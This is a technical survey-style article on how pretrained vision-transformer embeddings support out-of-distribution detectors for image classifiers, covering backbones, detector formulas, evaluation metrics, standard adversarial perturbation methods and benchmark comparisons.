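# Pretrained vision-transformer embeddings and the adversarial robustness of simple out-of-distribution detectors

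## Pretrained vision transformers, post-hoc detectors and attacks on them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input belongs to the classes or data that a machine-learning system was built for. Inputs that belong are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. An image classifier needs this check because it cannot reject an input. A network trained to tell airplanes, trains, dogs and cats apart divides its probability among those four labels for any picture, including one of a toaster or random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple detector for deep networks and a way to measure its performance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the field's name to their paper.

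Many recent out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors use a large pretrained network, the backbone, to turn an image into a vector of numbers, its embedding. A simple rule then computes an OOD score from the embedding or from the class outputs derived from it. Such a rule is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on an already trained model without retraining. With vision transformers as backbones, these detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar images very well on clean data. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that an attacker computes to change a network's output, and it can target an OOD score in the same way. A detector's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its decisions stay correct under such changes.

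### From patches to an embedding

The transformer is a network design from language processing. It operates on a sequence of vectors, or tokens, which in text stand for words or parts of words. Its central operation, self-attention, updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the sequence, so the cost grows with the square of the sequence length. As *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) points out, this rules out treating every pixel as a token. The vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, uses square patches instead. An image of $H \times W$ pixels and patches of $P \times P$ pixels give

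$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 196 of them. Each colour patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix $E$ maps to a vector of length $D$. The network puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position vector to every token, since self-attention by itself carries no information about where a patch lay in the image:

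$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Each of the $L$ layers then does two things:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is self-attention, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and LN rescales the values to keep them in a steady range. The class token starts out identical for every image, so any differences in its final state come from the patches. *A Light Recipe* explains that for a photograph of a cat, the class token should draw mostly on the patches that show the head, tail and whiskers. The final state of the class token is the embedding of the whole image, $z = f(x)$. The other $N$ output vectors are patch embeddings, which some applications also use.

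Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined three sizes: ViT-Base (12 layers, $D$ = 768, 86 million parameters), ViT-Large (24 layers, $D$ = 1,024, 307 million) and ViT-Huge (32 layers, $D$ = 1,280, 632 million). A name such as ViT-L/16 gives the size and the patch width.

### Pretraining with labels, captions or neither

The original method of pretraining is supervised. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used, among other collections, ImageNet-21k, which holds 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. A classification layer on top of the embedding outputs one number per class, and training adjusts the whole network until the right class gets the highest number. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a new task with $K$ classes by replacing that layer with a new one of size $D \times K$ and continuing training on the task's own images. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan,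 2021) builds its detectors on the embedding just before the final layer of a fine-tuned ViT. The alternative to fine-tuning is a frozen backbone, whose weights stay as released.

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) replaces class labels with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. In a batch of $B$ pairs there are $B^2$ possible combinations, of which $B$ are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the $B^2 - B$ false ones. With image embeddings $z_i$ and text embeddings $t_i$ scaled to length one, the loss is

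$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_i\cdot t_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a learned temperature that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The first term matches each image to its text among all texts in the batch, and the other matches each text to its image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Because images and texts end up in one space, CLIP can classify without any training images for the task: it embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for every class name and picks the phrase nearest to the image. This is zero-shot classification.

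DINO needs neither labels nor text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, described it as self-distillation: a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network that is itself an average of earlier students. From each image the procedure takes two large crops and several small ones, and distorts their colours and sharpness at random. The teacher processes only the large crops, the student all of them. Both convert their result into a probability distribution over a set of output dimensions that correspond to no named class, and the student minimises

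$$\sum_{x \in \text{large crops}}\;\; \sum_{x' \neq x} H\big(P_t(x), P_s(x')\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

so that a small crop showing an ear comes to yield the same output as a large crop showing the animal. The teacher receives no gradient. Its weights follow the student's slowly, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ between 0.996 and 1. Two networks could satisfy this loss trivially by giving one constant output for every image. Caron and colleagues prevent that by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output, which keeps any one dimension from dominating, and by sharpening the result, which keeps it from becoming uniform.

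DINOv2 scales up the method. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) kept the image-level loss on the class token and added a patch-level loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Another term penalises small distances between nearest neighbours in a batch, which spreads the embeddings apart. The team built the training set of 142 million images by automatically retrieving web images similar to those in curated collections such as ImageNet. They distilled the largest model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, into smaller ones, and intended the embeddings to be used without fine-tuning.

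Its successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, August 2025), is a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on a mixture consisting mainly of 1,689 million images from public Instagram posts. Long training at that size improves the class token but degrades the patch embeddings, which become similar to those of unrelated patches in the same image. To correct this, Gram anchoring penalises the squared difference between the student's matrix of pairwise patch similarities, $X_SX_S^\top$, and the same matrix from an earlier version of the model with better patch embeddings, $X_GX_G^\top$. The patch vectors can change without penalty as long as their pairwise similarities stay the same. DINOv3 also has smaller distilled versions, and *UltraBench 2* (September 2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, still included several of them as a strong general-purpose baseline.

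All of these objectives reward embeddings that group images by content, and the DINO family also rewards stability under random crops and colour changes. None has a term for perturbations that an attacker chooses. The labels ID and OOD refer to the downstream task, not to the backbone's pretraining data. DINOv2's 142 million pretraining images may well include toasters, but a toaster is still OOD for a system that sorts airplanes, trains, dogs and cats.

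### Post-hoc detectors

Many papers use a confidence score, which is high for ID inputs, while others use a distance, which is high for OOD inputs. In all the formulas below, a higher score $S$ means the input is more likely to be OOD.

Two detectors read the classifier's output. Let $a_1, \dots, a_K$ be the logits, the raw class outputs before normalisation, and $p_k = e^{a_k}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$ the softmax probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), treats a low top probability as a sign of unfamiliarity:

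$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy of the logits instead:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{a_k/T}$$

with a temperature $T$ that can simply be 1. The two are closely related. At $T = 1$, $S_{\text{energy}} = \log \max_k p_k - \max_k a_k$, so the energy is the log of the top probability minus the top logit. Logits of (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5, −5) give identical probabilities and therefore identical MSP scores, but their energies are about −10 and −5. MSP discards the overall size of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that this size carries information, because training tends to push the top logit up for ID data. They negate the energy when they apply a threshold; *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant diseases, uses it directly as an OOD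 score, as here.

The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), works on embeddings. It models each ID class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean $\mu_k$, taken over the $n_k$ training embeddings of that class, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

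$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z)$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the usual spread. A deviation therefore counts for much more in a direction where ID embeddings hardly vary than in one where they vary a lot. The classes share one covariance matrix because, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains, a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. CIFAR-100, a common collection of small photographs, has 500 training images per class, while a ViT-Base embedding has 768 dimensions. Pooling the 100 classes gives 50,000 examples. Some papers multiply the distance by ½, which does not change the ranking.

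Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term. In the form that Fort (2022) gives in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*,

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

where $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all ID embeddings without regard to class. If an embedding is unusual in a way that has nothing to do with which class it belongs to, both terms grow and the difference stays about the same. The score can be negative. Its inventors meant it chiefly for near-OOD images, which resemble the ID data in style and differ only in content.

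The $k$-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds and needs no class labels. It stores the embeddings of the ID training images and measures how far away the $k$-th closest of them lies:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Users often scale all embeddings to length one before measuring distance. The squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the nearest embeddings are also those with the highest cosine similarity. Caron and colleagues tested DINO's embeddings with a similar classifier, in which the nearest stored images vote on the label. The detector uses the distance to those images instead of their votes.

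Maximum concept matching (MCM) is the counterpart of MSP for zero-shot CLIP. It needs only the names of the ID classes, with text embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{\cos(z,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,t_j)/\tau}}$$

The user of this detector chooses the temperature $\tau$. Fort's experiments with CLIP use a different score, the highest similarity to any OOD name minus the highest similarity to any ID name, which requires names for the expected OOD classes too.

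### AUROC and FPR95

A detector in use needs a threshold above which it rejects an image. To compare detectors without settling on one, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain meaning, which Hendrycks and Gimpel spell out: the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. With OOD as the positive class,

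$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}})$$

with ties counted as half. Suppose three ID images score 1, 2 and 3 and two OOD images score 2.5 and 4. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, which makes 83%. Perfect separation gives 100% and random scores give 50%.

Suppose an attacker now lowers the two OOD scores to 1.5 and 0.5. The OOD image has the higher score in only one of the six pairs, so the attacked AUROC is 17%. Below 50%, the detector usually ranks attacked OOD images as more familiar than ID images. At 0%, every attacked OOD image scores below every ID image. The defender could recover the separation by reversing the sign of the score, but this would also reverse the ranking of unattacked images, and the defender does not know in advance which images have been altered.

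FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, describes a single threshold, and papers use it in two ways. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold $\theta$ is the one at which the detector catches 95% of OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that it flags along with them:

$$\mathrm{FPR95} = P(S_{\text{ID}} > \theta), \quad \text{with } P(S_{\text{OOD}} > \theta) = 0.95$$

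If ID is the positive class, as in Liu and colleagues, the detector accepts 95% of ID images and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that slip through:

$$\mathrm{FPR95} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} \le \theta), \quad \text{with } P(S_{\text{ID}} \le \theta) = 0.95$$

Lower FPR95 is better whether OOD or ID is the positive class, but values from the two conventions are not comparable. If 10% of the OOD images score below every ID image and the other 90% score above every ID image, the AUROC is 90%. With OOD as positive, FPR95 is 100%, because the threshold must drop below all ID scores to catch 95% of the OOD images. With ID as positive, it is 10%. An attack that succeeds on a minority of OOD images can therefore appear to succeed completely in one paper and only modestly in another. Treating ID as positive is also closer to how detectors are used in practice, since an operator can set the threshold from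 ID data alone, before seeing any OOD images or attacks. AUROC doesn't depend on the convention, because swapping the two classes and negating the scores leaves it unchanged.

### Three questions behind the phrase "robust detector"

Papers on robust OOD detection measure different things under one name.

| Attack | What the attacker perturbs | What the attacker wants | The detector succeeds if it |
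|---|---|---|---|
| OOD→ID | an OOD image | acceptance as a familiar class | still rejects the image |
| ID→OOD | an ID image | rejection of a valid input | still accepts the image |
| Classifier attack | an ID image | a wrong class label | flags the image |

*Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) calls the result of an OOD→ID attack a silent false positive, such as a confident "cat" for an image of something else. It calls the result of an ID→OOD attack a silent false negative, because the system discards an input that it should have processed. A classifier attack is designed without considering the detector, so anyone who tests a detector against one hopes the altered image looks abnormal enough to be detected.

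Suppose an attacker slightly alters the pixels of a cat photograph given to the system for airplanes, trains, dogs and cats. A human still sees a cat, but the classifier's output changes from "cat" to "dog" and the OOD score rises above the threshold, so the system rejects the picture. In a study of ID→OOD attacks, this counts as a failure because the system rejected a valid cat image, but in a study of classifier attacks it counts as a success because the system withheld a wrong label. Inkawhich and colleagues expect their ID→OOD attack to change the predicted class too, because it displaces the embedding that both the classifier and the detector depend on.

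The two aims conflict. A detector that flagged every perturbed image would catch all classifier attacks, but ID→OOD attacks would always succeed against it. A detector whose score never changed under perturbation would be immune to ID→OOD and OOD→ID attacks, but it would accept the cat labelled "dog". *A Simple Unified Framework* lists both OOD samples and adversarial attacks in its title as detection targets, while Hendrycks and Gimpel addressed the detection of adversarial examples in a separate paper. AUROCs from different kinds of study are not interchangeable, because they compare different groups of images. For OOD→ID attacks, the AUROC compares perturbed OOD images with clean ID images, and for ID→OOD attacks, it compares clean OOD images with perturbed ID images. For classifier attacks, perturbed ID images take the place of the OOD class.

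### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The attacker works within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Papers usually state it as a multiple of 1/255, because image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step. The gradient $\nabla_x S(x)$ gives, for every pixel value, how fast the OOD score rises as that value rises. The attacker keeps only its sign:

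$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x)\big) \;\;\text{(ID→OOD)}, \qquad x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x)\big) \;\;\text{(OOD→ID)}$$

If the score were a linear function of the pixels, no perturbation within the budget could do better. The change in score would be the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry, and that sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the score.

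Real scores are not linear, and the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each. For an OOD→ID attack from the starting image $x_0$,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big)$$

and for an ID→OOD attack the minus becomes a plus. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ resets any pixel value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to the edge of the allowed interval, and clips the result to valid brightness. The symbols need some care in reading. Fort's procedure repeats sign steps without a projection and measures the size of the perturbation afterwards, and the $\varepsilon$ in his update formula is the step size, written $\alpha$ here.

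$S$ can be the score from any of the detectors above. By the chain rule, its gradient is the product of two parts, the derivative of the embedding with respect to the pixels and the derivative of the score with respect to the embedding. The first depends on the backbone. The second often has a simple formula. For the squared Mahalanobis distance it is $2\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$, where $k$ is the nearest class, and for the nearest-neighbour distance it is the unit vector pointing from the stored neighbour to $z$. A classifier attack uses the same method but replaces $S$ with the classification loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class, and increases that loss.

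In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and computes these gradients exactly. An attacker without the weights can query a system that returns scores and estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to many small changes in the input. Alternatively, the attacker can mount a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on other models and applies it to the target. Optimising against several models at once makes the perturbation more likely to transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that frozen backbones give attackers an unusual advantage. Few organisations can train such models, everyone downloads them from the same public sites, and download counts show which are popular, so an attacker can plausibly guess the exact backbone and come close to white-box conditions. If the backbone is fine-tuned on private data, the attacker no longer has an exact copy but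 can still use the public model as a substitute.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector or defence and aimed at it. This is a separate matter from access to weights. An attacker may hold every weight of a classifier and still run an ordinary classifier attack that ignores the detector sitting beside it. The adaptive version would seek a perturbed image $x'$ that maximises

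$$-\log p_y(x') - \lambda\, S(x')$$

within the budget, so that the label changes while the OOD score stays low, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two. A detector that catches images from the ordinary attack may miss these.

A detector's AUROC under a particular attack is also only an upper bound on its AUROC under the best perturbation within the same budget. A successful perturbation proves that the detector is vulnerable at that budget, but a failed search may be due to too few steps, a poor step size or an ill-chosen objective.

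## Clean data: how well pretrained vision transformers separate unfamiliar images

In 2021, a common test of near-OOD detection used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two datasets contain similar kinds of images but different classes. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, including types of mammals, flowers and vehicles, and CIFAR-10 has ten others, such as cat and ship. The best published detector had an AUROC of about 85% on this task. Several methods were already close to 99% on far-OOD tasks, where the OOD images differ plainly in style as well as content, for example at telling CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers. Fort and colleagues used pretrained transformers to narrow the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD detection.

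They took a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-100. They then computed two OOD scores, MSP from the class probabilities and the Mahalanobis distance from the embedding. They left out data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) because the embeddings were better without it. The fine-tuning used no CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 91.89% with MSP and 95.53% with the Mahalanobis distance. A hybrid that passes the image through a convolutional network before the transformer reached 96.23%.

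Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and roughly estimated their AUROC at 96%. They picked out the CIFAR-10 images from a mix of both collections, so they had to remember only ten classes instead of a hundred, and they do not claim that people could do no better. The figure indicates that the task is hard, but it is too weak to justify calling the detector human-level.

### What the backbone and the detector each contribute

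The rise from 85% to 96% mixes several changes at once, since the earlier record belonged to a quite different kind of model. A better guide is the set of backbones that Fort and colleagues put through the same procedure, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD:

| Backbone | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | yes | 87.01% | 81.15% | 81.71% |
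| BiT R101x3 | yes | 91.55% | 83.69% | 90.10% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | yes | 90.40% | 90.22% | 95.31% |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 90.95% | 91.89% | 95.53% |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B/16 | yes | 91.71% | 92.08% | 96.23% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | yes | 88.71% | 88.82% | 93.05% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | no | 88.95% | 81.25% | 88.78% |

BiT (Big Transfer) is a ResNet, a widely used type of convolutional network, and it had the same ImageNet-21k pretraining as the ViT. With MSP as the detector, replacing BiT R50x1 with ViT-B/16 adds 10.7 points of AUROC, and then replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance adds another 3.6. Changing the detector first adds only 0.6 points, and changing the backbone then adds 13.8. About 3 points of the 14.4-point total gain therefore come from combining the two changes, because the Mahalanobis distance helps much only on embeddings that suit it.

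Gains in AUROC points also understate the detector's contribution when AUROC is already high. Switching to the ViT backbone cuts the share of image pairs ranked in the wrong order from 18.9% to 8.1%. Switching the detector to the Mahalanobis distance then cuts it to 4.5%, removing almost half of the remaining errors.

This division depends on the task. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance raises BiT R50x1's score from 85.87% to 95.52%, but ViT-B/16's only from 97.68% to 98.42%. On this task, changing BiT's detector closes most of the gap between the weakest and strongest combinations of model and detector.

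Classification accuracy does not explain the ViT's lead. BiT R101x3 classifies CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16, yet its AUROC is 5.4 points lower with the Mahalanobis distance and 8.2 points lower with MSP.

Self-attention alone does not explain the ViT's success either. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches, but it has no attention. It mixes information between patches using small networks with the same weights for every image, whereas self-attention computes new mixing weights for each image. MLP-Mixer's AUROC of 95.31% is only 0.2 points below that of ViT-B/16. If attention were the main reason for the ViT's success, removing it should have lowered the AUROC much more. Fort and colleagues take the result as further evidence that large-scale pretraining helps the ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. Why it does is still unknown. The patch-based design shared by the ViT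 and MLP-Mixer is one possible explanation, but BiT also gained 8.4 points from a larger network, so the size of the comparison model matters too.

The DINO backbone uses attention but still scores lower than the larger BiT, at 88.78% against 90.10%. Its fine-tuned accuracy is about two points below that of the standard ViT-B/16, so Fort and colleagues added a supervised ViT and stopped its fine-tuning at nearly the same accuracy as DINO's. That model reached 93.05%. They attribute the 4.3-point gap between it and DINO to the use of labels during pretraining. Fuller fine-tuning accounts for the remaining 2.5 points up to 95.53%.

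Information about the OOD classes raises the scores further. Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings with extra outputs for the OOD classes, and used the total probability of the ID classes to measure familiarity. Training on one image per OOD class gave an AUROC of 98.7%, and ten gave 99.46%. With CLIP and only the names of the OOD classes, they reached 94.8%. Operators can use these methods only if they know in advance which unfamiliar classes will appear.

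### When fine-tuning helps and when it hurts

Fort and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional projection of embeddings of sunflowers and turtles from CIFAR-100 and automobiles from CIFAR-10. The pretrained ViT already separated the classes, but its Mahalanobis distances did not single out the automobiles until it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning contracts each ID class around its mean, which reduces the spread against which Mahalanobis distance is measured.

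By 2025, better self-supervised backbones had made it possible to skip this step. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six frozen ViT-Base models, including DINO, DINOv2 and three relatives of CLIP. The ID data were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, and the OOD images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. DINOv2 with the k-NN detector did best. Its average FPR95, the share of OOD images mistaken for ID, was 29.27%, compared with 54.23% for SigLIP, one of the CLIP relatives.

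Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k in the ordinary way and applied k-NN again:

| OOD images | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, fine-tuned | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.01% | 5.67% | 98.26% | 97.65% |
| Places | 42.78% | 43.25% | 88.89% | 88.21% |
| SUN | 35.96% | 36.42% | 91.51% | 90.21% |
| Textures | 35.30% | 28.04% | 91.05% | 92.66% |

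They conclude that plain fine-tuning degrades detection, and detection does get worse on three of the four collections. But those losses are small, and the gain on Textures is large enough to lower the average FPR95 to 28.34%. The mean AUROC barely changes, from 92.4% to 92.2%. For k-NN, fine-tuning raised classification accuracy by about four points but hardly improved detection. MSP detection was worse, with an average FPR95 of 40.85% on the frozen model and 48.13% in the main comparison, where the k-NN results exactly match those of the fine-tuned network.

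Several differences could explain the contrast with 2021. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many classes as ImageNet-1k, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the boundary between ID and OOD becomes harder to learn as the number of classes grows. The pretrained models also differ, since Oquab and colleagues designed DINOv2's embeddings for use without fine-tuning. The detector changed from Mahalanobis distance, which benefits directly when the ID classes contract, to k-NN, which measures plain distances without accounting for their spread.

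The fine-tuning method also matters. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last transformer layer with several copies, one for each group of related classes. They also trained on blends of two images, adjusting the proportions to how well the model already recognised each class. This lowered the average FPR95 to 17.01%, so adapting DINOv2 to the ID data is not harmful in itself.

### Training method and the ranking of detectors

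If fine-tuning can help or hurt the same detector, a ranking of detectors on one backbone may not hold on another. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) isolated the effect of training by testing 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of one convolutional network, ResNet-50, against eight OOD collections. All 56 versions were trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes.

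Up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.19%, more accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (rank correlation 0.38). Most of the less accurate models in that range were trained adversarially, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Above 76.19%, the correlation was −0.08, which is so weak that it is better evidence that extra accuracy stops helping than that it does harm. The kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The combination of training recipe and detector explained 21%, far more than either did alone.

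Part of the link between accuracy and detection comes from what MSP measures. Krumpl and colleagues calculated separate AUROCs for ID images the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. MSP separated OOD images from the correctly labelled images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from the mislabelled ones with only 67.7%. For k-NN, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. A more accurate classifier mislabels fewer ID images, so MSP's overall AUROC can rise even if it gets no better at recognising unfamiliar content.

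Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet, and included fine-tuned ViTs. They used statistical tests to find which detectors were indistinguishable from the best. On a convolutional network, scores computed from the logits, such as the energy, did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the embeddings did best as the images became less similar to the ID data. On the fine-tuned ViTs, the leading groups consisted mainly of scores that measure a residual, which is the part of a new embedding that cannot be reproduced from the directions in which ID embeddings vary most. Fort and colleagues had compared only MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, so their results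 show that the Mahalanobis distance works well on a fine-tuned ViT but don't establish that it is the best detector available.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these rankings to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's training embeddings to contract onto their class means while the classifier's weights align with those means. Their convolutional networks were close to collapse, but their ViTs were not. Models with similar degrees of collapse tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. They could also pick a good shortlist of detectors for a new convolutional network using only the collapse measurements. The shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size on ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs. So there is no established way to choose the best detector for a pretrained ViT from the model itself.

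Normalisation is another example of a change that suits some embeddings and not others. The Mahalanobis distance did well on CIFAR-sized tasks but was unreliable on ImageNet. Müller and Hein proposed a remedy in 2025 under the name Mahalanobis++: scale every embedding to length one, $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and only then estimate the class means and the shared covariance,

$$S_{\text{Maha++}}(x) = \min_k\,(\hat z-\hat\mu_k)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat z-\hat\mu_k)$$

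After normalisation, two embeddings that point in the same direction but differ in length get the same score. If length varies among ID images for reasons unrelated to their content, the original Mahalanobis distance includes that variation in the spread, and normalisation removes it. Normalisation also discards any information in the length. The relative Mahalanobis distance has a normalised version too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that normalisation improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on one convolutional network and in 61% on ViTs, although at CIFAR scale it seldom brought the detector into the leading group. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more than any other detector, while the original was best in 6%.

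### Fi-ImageNet-1k

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) is a much harder benchmark for these detectors, with OOD images taken from the ImageNet-1k validation set itself. An earlier relabelling project had assigned 2,597 of the set's 50,000 images to none of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these images using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of the most similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They judged 962 images to be ID and set 980 aside as ambiguous. The remaining 655 show something the annotators could name that is not an ImageNet-1k class. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

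These images are difficult because ImageNet's creators had already accepted them as members of an ID class. They also come from the same source as the ID images, so a detector cannot use differences in style between two collections.

Their difficulty fits what Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) observed in the embeddings of a ViT-B/16 in *Sparsity as a Key*. They rewrote each embedding as a combination of a few learned features and identified the features typical of each ImageNet class. When the classifier labelled an OOD image "plant pot", the plant-pot features were active, though more weakly than for real plant pots, and those of an unrelated class were almost inactive. An OOD image thus activates the features of the class it resembles, but more weakly, and the closer the resemblance, the smaller the difference a detector can use.

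Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight backbones. DINOv2 and DINOv3 stayed frozen, with only a linear classifier trained on top, and the other six were ImageNet classifiers with all their weights trained. The FPR95 values for five of the backbones, again with ID as the positive class, were:

| Backbone | MSP | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis++ | Best of 21 |
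|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 82.3% | 83.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 75.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 66.4% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 79.1% | 76.0% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 80.2% | 84.0% | 93.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 64.4% | 64.4% |

On all eight backbones, one of four versions of the Mahalanobis distance was either the best detector or within 2.3 points of the best. The choice of version can make a large difference. On DINOv3-7B, the original version accepted 93.0% of the OOD images, barely better than chance at this threshold, while the relative normalised version accepted 64.4%. On ViT-B/16, all four were within 1.5 points of each other. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector using the same images on which they report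 results, so an operator without labelled OOD images should expect somewhat worse results.

The 64.4% is the lowest value for any combination of these backbones and detectors. It comes from a model with 6.7 billion parameters, but EVA02-L, a fine-tuned ViT with 305 million, is only 0.6 points behind. That is a difference of four images out of 655, well within the sampling error. Across 14 other OOD collections, EVA02-L was clearly ahead, with a mean FPR95 of 21.2% against 27.8% for DINOv3-7B, 29.5% for ViT-B/16 and 30.3% for DINOv2-g, each with its best detector. Scale and self-supervised pretraining on more images did not make the frozen models better than a smaller, fine-tuned one.

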